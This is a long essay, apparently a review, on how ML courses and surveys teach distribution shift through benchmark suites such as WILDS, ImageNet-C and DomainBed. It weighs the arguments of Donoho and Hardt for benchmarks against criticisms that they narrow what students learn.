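The March 2022 lecture in Berkeley's CS 182 has a section titled "Characterizing real-world distribution shift", which consists of benchmarks: five ImageNet test sets, WILDS, and the language dataset ANLI. The slides do not sort shifts into covariate, label and concept shift, so students have to learn what shift is mainly from the examples.

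The lecturer acknowledged the limits of this. One slide describes the examples as "illustrative and representative, not exhaustive" and presents benchmark design as a compromise between ease of use and closeness to real applications. The ImageNet test sets are easy to use because any model trained on ImageNet can run on them. On the slides, the lecturer then asked "But is it the full picture?" and questioned whether such sets represent the problems practitioners face. This is a good question, but the lecturer answered it with another suite, WILDS.

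The suites also influence which methods the lecture covers. WILDS provides domain labels for training, and the lecturer left methods that use them for the next session. The ImageNet test sets provide no extra information, so the remedies for them are larger models, larger datasets and heavier data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). According to a slide on the state of the art, the best scores on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch came from vision transformers that had first learned to fill in hidden parts of images. The slide on larger models and datasets is headed "Improves 'robustness'?" The doubt is reasonable, since Hendrycks and Dietterich had traced most of newer networks' gains on ImageNet-C to better accuracy in general.

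Unlike the other suites, ANLI did not start from a list of the kinds of difficulty to test. An annotator gets a premise and has to write a sentence that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. If a strong model correctly identifies the relation, the annotator tries again; if the model gets it wrong, other annotators check the sentence. The dataset therefore contains whatever tricks the annotators thought of, but once they finish, it is fixed like any other test set.

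At the University of Pennsylvania, Eric Wong's slides from September 2022 rely even more on one suite, WILDS. They begin with a map of where Americans say "pop" and where they say "soda", then show a content-moderation model with 92.2% average accuracy and the word "but…". The other 11 of the 13 slides on the subject consist of an introduction to WILDS and one slide for each of its ten datasets. The dataset slides contain little text beyond the names, so they are a poor record of the lecture, and Wong may have spent the time on what caused each shift. Course notes on distribution shift from the same university discuss which part of the joint distribution changes.

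Intro to ML Safety, an online course by Dan Hendrycks and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, approaches distribution shift through the study of accidents. According to the course's *Schedule*, an early lecture on "black swans", extreme events without precedent, covers unknown unknowns and long-tailed distributions. A later lecture, "Black Swan Robustness", covers stress tests such as ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ANLI and ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects in unusual positions.

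The pairing is awkward because a black swan is a case of open-ended novelty, while ImageNet-C is a list of fifteen corruptions. At least one person who took the course, an oil and gas engineer with no work experience in machine learning, noticed something similar. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, the engineer could not see how the black swan lecture differed from the one on adversarial robustness, and doubted that its stressors were particularly extreme. The engineer also thought that training a detector with one dataset as normal and another as outliers was useful mainly when one already knows which data are which. Thomas Woodside, who helped create the course, replied that such a detector can also flag kinds of input missing from the outlier dataset. He agreed that techniques for image classifiers might not carry over directly to much more powerful systems, but thought they gave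 insight into what general robustness requires.

The ML Safety Course schedule lists coding assignments for adversarial robustness and anomaly detection but none for black swan robustness, so students hear about the stress-test datasets without having to program with them.

Students in Montréal, by contrast, work with a suite directly. IFT 3710/6759, a course with team projects, offered WILDS as a project in 2024, with almost the same description as in 2022. A team may choose a single dataset. The suggested minimum is to reproduce a relevant method and then extend and improve it, although a team may instead analyse and compare several existing methods. Comparing methods seems more likely to teach students why a method works on one shift and fails on another, since a team can improve one method on one dataset without asking that question.

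The description also shows that someone can have the suite at hand and still misapply a concept. It correctly defines subpopulation shift as a change between training and test data in the proportions of domains that occur in both. But its example is that a land-use dataset might contain more shopping malls in America than in Africa, which is a difference in labels between two domains. For a subpopulation shift, the share of African images would have to change between training and testing.

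*Robust Machine Learning* (2024), a course at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, covers twelve weekly topics, including domain adaptation, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and continual learning. Students encounter benchmark suites mainly through papers. Most topics have three readings, with the DomainBed paper under domain generalization and the OpenOOD paper under OOD detection. Each week the instructor gives a lecture, and then three students present a paper each. One aim of the course is for students to be able to score the robustness of models with benchmarks, but the syllabus does not require any particular suite. Quizzes, talks and literature reviews count for 65% of the grade, and a project of the students' own design counts for the rest. The last topic is trade-offs, with a reading on real datasets where models that do better on familiar data do worse on shifted data.

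A web search for DomainBed and another for OpenOOD found no course that sets either suite as an assignment. The nearest case is the University of Zurich's *Master Project OpenOSR*, whose description points students to the OpenOOD package for ready-made detection methods. Many universities keep assignments behind a login, so this is weak evidence that none exist. But the computation required could well put teachers off DomainBed. Its protocol requires training 20 networks for each combination of algorithm and hidden domain, and running this search three times, so comparing just two algorithms on the four domains of PACS takes 480 training runs.

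### What the 2025 and 2026 syllabi contain

None of the five recent syllabi in the sample uses a suite as its frame, and only one names any of the four suites.

The University of Washington's *About the Course* (2025) outlines a theory course on generalization and uncertainty. One lecture covers both distribution shift and conformal prediction, which replaces a single predicted label with a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Graduate students summarize four papers in 100 to 300 words each, noting one strength and one limitation. The WILDS paper is only one of eight suggestions, so a student can finish the course without reading about a suite.

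The code list for IIT Bombay's autumn 2025 course *Robust Machine Learning* includes RobustBench, which tests resistance to adversarial examples, and JailbreakBench, which tests whether prompts can make a language model break its rules. The lectures cover anomaly detection, poisoned training data, adversarial attacks and distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for the worst distribution within some distance of the training data. The course mainly covers shifts that are caused by an attacker or defined by a mathematical set of possible distributions, with little on shifts caused by differences between cameras or hospitals.

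A time-series seminar at the University of Pennsylvania (2026) starts its paper discussions with a 2025 survey of out-of-distribution data. Students then read about a statistical test for whether two samples come from the same distribution, and about optimal transport, which can shift training data towards a target domain while moving it as little as possible overall. One session, on neural network architectures, has a leaderboard. For the main project, students apply adaptation methods to real time-series problems.

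The schedule of a project course at CMU (2026) has two lectures on distribution shift, after hyperparameter tuning and before privacy. Later lectures cover causality, intervention and performativity, in which a model's predictions change the behaviour it predicts. The shift lectures may well use WILDS or ImageNet-C as examples, but the schedule gives only titles. The course's earlier description, in *Machine Learning in Practice* (2025), includes experience with real problems where common assumptions, such as independent and identically distributed data, may not hold.

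William & Mary's *Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) focuses on domain adaptation and domain generalization, so it is the most likely of the five to use DomainBed's datasets. It has one programming homework and a final project in which each student applies several algorithms to a "challenge problem", but its public page does not list the data used.

These syllabi show that a course on shift can include much besides suites, such as statistical guarantees, attacks, causal questions and data that students bring themselves. They do not establish that suites have become less popular, because they come from different courses with different subjects. Montréal's is the only course that the sample shows using a suite in two separate years, and its WILDS project barely changed between them.

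Illustration is the most common use across the whole sample, if assigned reading counts as illustration. Intro to ML Safety and the UMBC and Washington courses use suites this way, as does Columbia's *Topics in Trustworthy AI*, which lists the DomainBed paper in a session on invariance. Only the Montréal course sets a suite as a project, though Zurich partly does so. A suite frames Wong's slides and about half of the CS 182 lecture. No suite frames a complete course, even the two devoted entirely to shift, Hashimoto's *ML Under Distribution Shifts* at Stanford and a seminar at the Technion.

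### How surveys arrange the subject

Students also learn about distribution shift from surveys. The Pennsylvania seminar begins with one, and IIT Bombay assigns another for anomaly detection, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* by Salehi, Mirzaei and Hendrycks (2021).

Five more surveys show how researchers organize the field. *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) and *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) review ways of training models for unseen domains. Yang and colleagues and Miyai and colleagues cover OOD detection and related problems. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviews how researchers test models under shift. The table also includes *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which is a benchmark rather than a survey but is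 intended to bring together most of the commonly used datasets.

| Work | Main arrangement | Role of datasets and suites |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Method | Background catalogue, sorted by application; one paragraph on WILDS; DomainBed's rules for choosing a model |
| Wang and colleagues | Theory, then method | Late section with 18 datasets, ten of them from WILDS; a small comparison with the survey's own code |
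| Yang and colleagues | Task, partly by kind of shift, then method | Example benchmarks for each task; benchmark conventions help to separate two of the tasks |
| Miyai and colleagues | How each task has changed, then method | Evidence of which tasks are still active |
| Yu and colleagues | Whether labelled, unlabelled or no test data are available | The main subject of the part on labelled test data, with datasets sorted by data type |
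| *ODP-Bench* | Source of the dataset, with the kind of shift noted | The whole content |

None of the five surveys is organized mainly by dataset, and four organize most of their material by method. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) is described in its subtitle as task-oriented, and its references range from reinforcement learning to lidar and dialogue systems. The first examples still come from datasets. Zhou and colleagues open by asking whether a classifier trained on photos would work on sketches, and Wang and colleagues' first figure shows PACS.

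A survey can also explain things that a table of scores cannot. Wang and colleagues begin with a bound on a classifier's error in a new domain:

target error ≤ source error + distance between the two input distributions + λ

The distance here includes only differences that the available classifiers could exploit, and λ is the lowest combined error that any one of those classifiers can achieve on both domains. If λ is large, no available classifier does well on both, and making the input distributions more alike will not fix that. One cannot tell from a poor score on cartoons which of the three terms is responsible.

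They also review a theorem that bounds the error in estimating a classifier's average risk over all possible domains from M training domains with n examples each. Like DomainBed's leave-one-domain-out rule, the theorem assumes that all domains come from one common distribution. Two of the bound's three terms shrink only as 1/√M, so quadrupling the number of cameras halves them, however many photos each camera takes.

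When it comes to interpreting benchmark scores, the survey is less convincing. Wang and colleagues compared seven methods on PACS using DeepDG, their own simplified alternative to DomainBed, which can run every experiment on one machine. Plain ERM averaged 81.2%, the two best methods 82.0% and the worst 79.9%. This agrees with DomainBed's finding that specialized methods hardly beat ERM. Wang and colleagues nevertheless remain optimistic. They suggest that current evaluation schemes may be inappropriate, or that the gaps between domains may be too small for the methods to show their value, and they point to large gains in recognizing the same person across different cameras. The suggestion about small gaps fits poorly with their own results, in which ERM scored 95.5% when photos were the hidden domain and 74.5% when cartoons were. (Cartoons may simply be harder, however, and their table has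 no score on cartoons for a model that had cartoons in its training data.)

Catalogues compiled from other papers can also contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues list 45,000 images in the WILDS tumour dataset, while Zhou and colleagues list 455,954. The larger figure must be closer to the true size, since *ODP-Bench* lists 302,436 images in the training set alone.

### When the benchmark helps to define the problem

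In OOD detection, benchmarks can illustrate tasks as well as test methods. Yang and colleagues show how the MNIST digits can serve four tasks. In one-class novelty detection, one digit is normal and the other nine are new. In multi-class novelty detection, the digits 0 to 5 are normal and 6 to 9 are new. Open-set recognition uses the same division but also requires the model to tell the six normal digits apart. Outlier detection has no separate training stage, and the task is to find a few wrong digits mixed into a set of images of one digit. This would make a useful classroom exercise because all four tasks use the same images.

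Other distinctions are largely matters of custom. Open-set recognition usually divides the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while OOD detection usually takes the unknown classes from other datasets. Yang and colleagues say that both address the same problem, although open-set research also discourages the use of extra training data. By 2024, Miyai and colleagues considered the two fields no longer distinct in work with vision-language models. OOD detection researchers had begun dividing ImageNet's own classes into known and unknown, as open-set researchers did. In their survey, Miyai and colleagues found 13 papers on OOD detection with such models at leading venues by June 2024, and none labeled as open-set recognition.

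Research also became inactive on one-class semantic anomaly detection, in which a model learns one class and has to flag everything else. Miyai and colleagues attribute this partly to high scores, which had reached about 99% on the usual CIFAR and ImageNet-30 tests. They do not consider the problem finished and expect that harder datasets with finer distinctions could revive it. A student who chose topics from active leaderboards would probably not come across this task.

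The concentration on images also affects which kinds of shift students see. Yu and colleagues observe that most of the visual datasets cover only one kind of shift, and they doubt whether recorded attributes such as style or source are enough to simulate real conditions. They also describe WhyShift, a benchmark of 22 settings that use tables of data about people, taxi trips or accidents. Changes in P(Y|X) are common there, probably because the tables leave out relevant variables, whereas covariate shift dominates in images and text. For example, if a table records people's age and occupation but not local wage levels, people in different states can have identical rows but different incomes. Students who see only image suites could easily conclude that the correct answer for a given input almost never changes.

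The people who build the suites also write many of the surveys and courses. Hendrycks helped create ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, designed Intro to ML Safety and co-wrote the survey that IIT Bombay assigns. Jingkang Yang led both OpenOOD and the 2021 survey of OOD detection. Their knowledge of the datasets is useful, but their overlapping roles mean that a suite's appearance in a survey or syllabus is not always an independent judgement of its value.

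### ODP-Bench and the search for breadth

*ODP-Bench* gathers 29 datasets, 1,444 trained models and ten algorithms because earlier tests were narrow. The algorithms predict how well an existing model will do on new, unlabelled data, rather than trying to make it more robust. An ecologist would want this prediction before trusting a classifier at a new site.

One of the ten algorithms, average thresholded confidence, is simple enough for a homework exercise. Suppose a classifier is right on 800 of 1,000 labelled validation photos. The algorithm finds the threshold that the classifier's confidence exceeds on exactly 800 of those photos. If the classifier's confidence exceeds the same threshold on 550 of 1,000 unlabelled photos from the new site, the predicted accuracy is 55%. The prediction will be too high if the classifier is confidently wrong at the new site, perhaps because it has learned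 to recognize a species by its usual background. Yu and colleagues had already warned that methods based on confidence have trouble with such shortcuts.

*ODP-Bench* scores an algorithm by how closely its ranking of models matches their true ranking by accuracy. Most of the algorithms did well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. Earlier work had most often used corruptions, so the methods looked more dependable than they were until this broader suite tested them. A class that tried them only on corrupted images would get the same false impression.

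The list is still uneven. According to its own labels, eight of the 29 datasets differ from their training data in how the data were collected, five in style, four in corruptions, three in camera location, three in demographics and two in background. Of the other four, one differs in time, one in both time and region, and one in laboratory batch, while the last consists of adversarially selected photos. All 29 are classification tasks, 27 with images and two with text. None contains tabular data, where changes in P(Y|X) are most common.

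## The case for teaching robustness through benchmark suites

Most courses that use benchmark suites treat them only as illustrations or assigned reading. Supporters of suites can fairly object that students learn most by running one. The statistician David Donoho and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt make the fullest case for this view. They discuss benchmarks in general, but their arguments apply to distribution shift with little adjustment.

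### Claims that can turn out wrong

Beginners' ideas about robustness are often plausible, and a benchmark suite lets them test those ideas. A student might reason that a tumour detector should ignore whatever differs between hospitals, so a method that makes the network's internal features similar across hospitals should beat plain ERM. This argument is hard to refute in a seminar, but with a suite the student can run the method on the same data and metric as everyone else and may find that it makes no difference.

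Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, attributes the speed of progress in machine learning to sharing data, sharing code, and competing on challenges that combine a public dataset with a fixed metric and a leaderboard. When all three practices take almost no effort, he calls the result "frictionless reproducibility." In his account, a field that shares data and code but has no challenges lacks a defined task, so people can explore a dataset together but no method can fail.

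Under these rules, a researcher claims only how a particular workflow, run with public code, performs on a particular public dataset by a particular metric. Donoho calls this "epistemic modesty". A student who adopts it will write that ERM with a certain network scored 85.7% on PACS, not that ERM "is robust". This is a good habit because "robust" means little unless the writer says what the model is robust to. Donoho also admits that the rules leave "an extremely limited agenda for research discussion".

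Benchmark suites build on an older idea, which the linguist Mark Liberman calls the common task framework. Liberman traces it to a US defence research programme that responded to a credibility crisis in language technology. *Pre-read*, a course handout by a co-author of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, introduces students to the framework. It quotes Donoho's view that no other idea from machine learning is so neglected in the training of statisticians, and asks students which pitfalls the framework helps to avoid.

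In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay that introduces his 2026 book of the same title, Hardt argues that benchmarks have worked because they tend to rank models correctly, even when the scores themselves mean little elsewhere. He writes that "all of this is true" of the criticisms that benchmarks narrow research, that researchers overfit to them, and that results do not carry over to the real world. But the order of popular models on CIFAR-10 largely matches their order on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size, and found that the main ImageNet-era networks ranked the same when trained on it from scratch.

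A class can therefore trust the ranking of networks more than their accuracy figures. Hardt warns that rankings are less reliable for models trained on huge web collections, since a worse model may rank higher because it has seen more data like the test. His remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before comparing them, which a class could do with small models. But rankings are useful only when the scores are far enough apart, and most scores on DomainBed are too close.

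### What DomainBed found

The closeness of those scores is the best evidence that students can learn scepticism from a suite. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed a hundred articles from a decade of research on domain generalization and collected the published scores of more than thirty algorithms. They then tuned plain ERM carefully, and it beat the best published average on all four datasets where they compared them.

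| Dataset | Best earlier published result | ERM in DomainBed | Best of eight specialized methods in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% | 98.1% (four methods tied) |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% | 86.0% (CORAL) |
| VLCS, photos from four collections | 75.9% | 77.4% | 78.7% (DANN) |
| Office-Home, objects in four styles | 65.5% | 67.5% | 69.0% (Mixup) |

The small gains in the last column are weak evidence for the specialized methods, because the winner changes from dataset to dataset and choosing the best of eight after seeing the results exaggerates its advantage. Of these methods, CORAL and DANN train the network to produce similar features across domains, and Mixup trains on blends of two images. Over all seven datasets, ERM averaged 67.0% and the eight methods ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%. No method beat ERM's average by more than a point under any of the three rules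 for choosing a model.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks for the experiment, partly because they repeated every search to guard against a method winning through one lucky choice of settings.

They suspect four reasons why ERM did so much better than the earlier literature suggested:

- They used ResNet-50, while most earlier work on PACS and VLCS had used the smaller ResNet-18.
- They used data augmentation, with random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale. Some of these changes may have resembled the differences between domains.
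- They tuned the settings carefully. Earlier papers had tuned inconsistently, and some may have used test data to do it.
- For Rotated MNIST, they used all the available digits instead of the customary 1,000.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not measure how much each factor contributed. The comparison of 85.7% with 84.5% on PACS does not show that ERM is the better algorithm, since a larger network might have improved the older method just as much. They say that the result does not refute earlier work. Their comparison under equal conditions is much stronger evidence, and a student who can explain why has learned how to read a results table.

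Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz are also sceptical about their own suite. They ask why anyone should expect a network that has seen only realistic photos to recognize cartoons, and point out that the easiest way to build a cartoon classifier would be to label a few cartoons. They suggest medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test.

### Whether anything has beaten ERM since

Specialized methods now beat ERM fairly often in reported scores. It is harder to say how much of that lead comes from the methods, and working this out would make a good assignment.

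The ERM baseline's score varies from paper to paper. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports a PACS score of 83.8% for ERM. It reports 85.5% for Fishr and 86.4% for SAGM, two specialized methods that act on the gradients during training. But ERM scored 85.7% in 2020. Against that figure, Fishr is slightly behind, and SAGM's lead is smaller than the 1.2-point uncertainty on its score. Comparing numbers across papers is risky, but the two-point difference between the two ERM scores is about as large as the improvements reported for Fishr and SAGM.

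More tuning can also help ERM itself. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2025 paper by Teterwak and colleagues in which ERM++, a better-tuned baseline, outperformed all recent specialized methods on DomainBed.

Some of the reported wins also depend on the oracle rule, which chooses models using labelled data from the hidden domain. Under this rule, *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports higher scores than ERM on all five of DomainBed's real datasets, though the method had no significant advantage on the two synthetic datasets. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) still uses training-domain validation, which is stricter.

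Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, report the best accuracy on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home among the five methods they compare. On PACS, their method scores 64.3% and ERM scores 62.2%, which is more than 20 points below DomainBed's ERM result. They froze a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained only a small network on top of it, so that differences between methods would come from the training objective. This is a reasonable way to compare objectives, but practitioners can't infer much from it about what they would gain. They also used test-domain accuracy to choose the weight of their method's penalty, while ERM has no such penalty to tune. When they trained the whole network and held out photos for testing, their method scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1%. Photos are the easiest domain in PACS, though, so the two methods might not tie on sketches.

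Results on WILDS are uneven. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports that its method raised average accuracy on the tumour slides from ERM's 88.7% to 96.7%, and worst-case accuracy from 68.3% to 90.9%. These are large gains, although its ERM average is again far from the original 70.3%. The official test set has only one hospital, so a separate worst-case figure suggests a different test. On the camera traps, the same method raised macro F1 only from 31.3 to 32.7, and a rival specialized method fell below ERM, at 30.2.

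Small gains on WILDS can easily be noise. In *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026), ERM's worst-region accuracy on the satellite images averaged 30.7% over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. A one-point improvement in a single run would therefore be almost no evidence that a method is better.

The fairest reading is that some specialized methods probably do help on some datasets, while general superiority over well-tuned ERM remains unproven.

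### Why ERM is hard to beat on these datasets

Students could wrongly conclude from this history that ERM is always good enough. Zhu and colleagues explain why it might not be. In the standard image suites, a dog has the same label in a photo and in a sketch, so one classifier can be right in every domain and knowing the domain adds little. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make a similar observation about all their datasets except Colored MNIST.

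Zhu and colleagues study the opposite case, which they call posterior drift, where the best label for the same input depends on the domain. Let R_pool be the lowest error that any classifier can achieve from the input x alone, and R_informed the lowest error when it also receives a description m of the domain. They prove that

E[γ(x, m) · D] ≤ R_pool − R_informed ≤ E[D]

Here D is 1 when the two best classifiers disagree and 0 otherwise. The margin γ is the probability of the most likely label minus that of the second most likely, given x and m. Domain information is therefore most valuable when it often changes the answer and the new answer is nearly certain.

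Labelling conventions for camera traps are an example. Suppose that when a bobcat has just left the frame, half of all projects label 90% of the photos "empty" and 10% "bobcat", and the other half do the reverse. A classifier given only the photo is wrong 50% of the time, however many photos it trains on. One also given the project's convention is wrong 10% of the time. The 40-point difference exactly equals the lower bound, since the classifiers disagree half the time with a margin of 0.8, and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

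The theorem compares the best possible classifiers, so it explains why information about the domain need not help on PACS, but not why methods designed to find stable features get no closer to the best classifier than ERM does. Instructors can use it to add the condition that DomainBed's result needs: ERM is hard to beat on datasets where inputs are labeled the same way in every domain.

### Shifts a class could not collect

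WILDS addresses the complaint that cartoons are unrealistic. Koh and colleagues built it with help from specialists in each field, using photos from hundreds of cameras and satellite images taken years apart. No class could assemble anything similar in a term. A class may also be unable to get medical data. Donoho notes that in some clinical research, only a few credentialed researchers ever see the data, under nondisclosure agreements.

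Students with only a few weeks to collect their own data would probably photograph the same objects with two phones or under two lamps. This is a useful exercise, and they would know exactly what they had changed. But it would not show them a shift that nobody designed, or make them ask which errors matter most to a pathologist or ecologist.

WILDS also contains a likely example of posterior drift. Its Amazon dataset treats each reviewer as a domain, and two reviewers can write nearly the same sentence but give different star ratings. Zhu and colleagues use review ratings as one of their examples and describe each domain by the reviewer's other texts. A class that runs ERM on both PACS and the Amazon reviews can discuss why one classifier might suit every drawing style but not every reviewer.

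### Whose error a narrow lesson would be

The main objection is that students who work through a fixed list of shifts will mistake the list for the whole subject. Supporters can reply that a suite is only a sample of shifts and that its builders say so. Koh and colleagues wrote that no model can be expected to handle an arbitrary shift, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned their own choice of datasets. Donoho, despite his enthusiasm, lists "dataset bias" and "challenge bias" as open problems and asks whether public datasets distort researchers' view of what is important. On this view, poor teaching is to blame if a student leaves the course believing that shift means fifteen corruptions.

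The reply works as a defence of the suites, but it justifies using them in class only if students discuss the results, such as why ERM did so well in DomainBed, and don't just see the final scores. The builders' cautions are in their papers, so a student who only installs the package, trains a model and reads off a macro F1 of 31.0 will not come across them. "Sample" is also a generous word, because WILDS left out datasets on which performance hardly dropped. A teacher has to explain this omission too.

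Teachers also can't count on research culture to supply the rest. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" of machine learning, under which researchers justify a new algorithm largely by beating the best benchmark score. Students who hope to publish therefore have good reason to care about the score first.

Donoho reports a case in which this seems to have happened. A doctoral student, Apratim Dey, told him about a Stanford computer science class on distribution shift in spring 2023. The first reading was a statistics paper, about 20 years old, that analysed shift with a probabilistic model. The students complained that they did not know whether the model described any real data, which is the scepticism that supporters of suites hope to encourage. But they also objected that they could not tweak such a model and that this kind of work would give them nothing to publish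 at a computer science conference. Donoho worries about "de-skilling", in which new researchers at first do not want to learn from such papers and later become unable to.

This is a second-hand story about one paper, and Donoho concedes that the complaints may not extend beyond it. The story is still a problem for the reply, because the course had included the theory. It had put the paper first on the reading list and told students that it was fundamental.

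## The case that benchmark scores narrow what students mean by shift

Critics of benchmark-based teaching expect students to base their idea of a subject such as distribution shift on whatever earns credit in it, so the Stanford students' complaints would not surprise these critics.

1. A benchmark suite contains a fixed list of shifts. This is true by definition.
2. A grade or ranking based on the suite's score rewards improvement on that list. This is a matter of logic, provided that the score alone decides the grade.
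3. Students learn what "shift" means largely from what earns them marks. This is a claim about how people learn, and it needs evidence.
4. Students therefore come to treat shift as a list to be covered. This follows only if they learn the list itself and not some more general skill that also raises the score, so it needs evidence too.

If R₁, …, R_K are a model's risks on the K listed shifts, the grade is some function g(R₁, …, R_K). Two models with the same K risks get the same grade, even if only one of them fails on every foggy night. A student who works on foggy nights gets no credit for it unless the work also lowers one of the listed risks.

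That exception could matter a lot. Hendrycks and Dietterich expected improvements on ImageNet-C to indicate "general robustness gains", because its corruptions are diverse and numerous. If they were right, a student who worked to raise the score would get better at robustness in general, and the list would do little harm. Only experiments on unlisted shifts can determine how far such gains carry over.

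### Earlier criticism of benchmarks

In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Wagstaff (2012) complained that machine learning had lost touch with its uses. Wagstaff counted 148 papers with experiments at a leading conference in 2011, of which 34 used only synthetic data or small public datasets from the UCI archive. Only one of the 148 interpreted its results in the context of the field the data came from. Researchers had competed for years to build the best iris or mushroom classifier, with no visible effect on botany or mycology. Accuracy figures also left out the stakes. An accuracy of 80% might be enough for identifying irises, but someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat may need 99% or more.

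Wagstaff also claimed that the archive had played down the skills of formulating problems and defining features, which left young researchers "unprepared to tackle new problems". This is close to the claim the narrowing argument depends on, but Wagstaff based it on informal discussions with other researchers. WILDS partly addresses this complaint, since Koh and colleagues worked with specialists and chose macro F1 because conservationists care about rare species. But a student who downloads the dataset gets no practice in making that decision, because it has already been made.

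*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. After walking through its rooms, he opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. Raji and colleagues argue that ImageNet and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, resemble this museum when people treat them as measures of general vision or language understanding. They call this a problem of construct validity, meaning that the test does not represent the ability in question, and argue that the solution "is not to add more rooms".

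They also describe how benchmark tasks were chosen. GLUE's tasks came from 30 proposals, collected through an informal survey of colleagues and then filtered for practical matters such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve. WILDS similarly left out datasets on which performance hardly dropped.

How well the museum comparison fits a robustness suite depends on what the suite's makers claim. Koh and colleagues never claimed to cover every shift. ImageNet-C is harder to judge. Its paper promises only "common" corruptions, but the hope of general gains rests on the number and variety of those corruptions, which comes close to claiming that a large enough collection is sufficient.

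The evidence about research communities is better than the evidence about students. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, used interviews, archives and computational analysis to trace how AI researchers came to judge progress mainly by predictive accuracy. After the disappointments of the 1980s, US government funders pushed the field towards measurable tasks. Benchmarks helped the field absorb new talent quickly and gave a clear sign of progress. Koch and Peterson credit this system with much of the field's success, but they also conclude that it discouraged exploration beyond ever-larger deep learning models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes their explanation that when only record accuracy earns high-status publications, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". *The Benchmarking Epistemology* cites a related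 finding that research increasingly concentrates on a few datasets from a few powerful institutions.

The bias can favour different methods at different times. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that around 2000, support vector machines looked stronger than neural networks on benchmarks, so researchers turned away from neural networks, which later prevailed. They want researchers to be trained to question the rules by which the field selects ideas, as well as to compete under them.

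These histories concern what researchers choose to work on, not what they understand "shift" to mean. A researcher can spend years lowering the error on fifteen corruptions to advance a career while knowing that others exist. Students have less at stake in one course than researchers have in a career, but they also know less about what the list leaves out.

In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, Hardt writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". That may be true of the field as a whole, which has other specialists to notice what a leaderboard misses, but benchmarks could still leave individual students with a narrow idea of shift.

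### Known and unknown unknowns

Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, describes a real case much like the camera traps. Scientists judge the health of streams partly by the insects in them, so Dietterich's group at Oregon State University trained a vision system to sort insect photos into 54 groups. The system did well on a separate test set. But a net dragged through a real stream also brings up leaves, twigs and other species, and the classifier had to put each into one of the 54 groups. The team then tried rejecting images that the classifier labeled with low confidence. At the threshold where the system rejected known insects at the same rate as it accepted unfamiliar objects, that rate was more than 20%.

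In Dietterich's terms, known unknowns are uncertain aspects of the world that a system can reason about explicitly, such as which of the 54 groups an insect belongs to. Unknown unknowns are aspects its models don't capture, such as the twig. A longer list can't eliminate them, because nobody can write down every condition that an action depends on. A car, for example, will start only if it has fuel, a charged battery, working parts and no potato in its tailpipe.

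Dietterich adds that a complete model would be undesirable even if someone could build it. As a rough rule from learning theory,

error rate ∝ model complexity / amount of training data

so a model ten times as complex needs ten times as much data to reach the same error rate.

The twig was unknown to the classifier but familiar to the entomologists. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, describes this difference using three nested regions. The modelled universe, which is what the system can represent, lies inside the known universe, which is what the designer knows about. Both lie inside a possible universe that presumably has no bounds. OpenOOD's outliers are outside the modelled universe but inside the known one, since the benchmark's makers picked them. Open-ended novelty is outside both. A student can therefore get an excellent score on inputs that are new to the model without ever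 meeting one that the class would find unfamiliar.

Dietterich thinks foundation models, which train on as much data as their makers can find, bring the modelled universe close to the known one. If so, more of the remaining surprises will be ones the designers did not foresee either.

### Builders who share the worry

Dietterich co-created ImageNet-C, so the worry about fixed lists is shared by people who build benchmarks. Its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, teaches about black swans in Intro to ML Safety. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) write that "not everything can be anticipated during training". They give the example of a stop sign, which may be tilted, partly hidden or made of lights, and which a driver should ignore if it is on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Their remedies nevertheless include more benchmarks, with rarer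 and more extreme events, which Raji and colleagues might say would still be incomplete.

ImageNet-C's long list of corruptions kept the test from changing and, according to Hendrycks (2022) in the thesis *Machine Learning Safety*, also made the benchmark harder to game. Hendrycks also presents ImageNet-C as a test of generalization "in the face of unknowns", but the corruptions are unknown only in the sense that the model is not trained on them, since anyone who develops a model can read the list.

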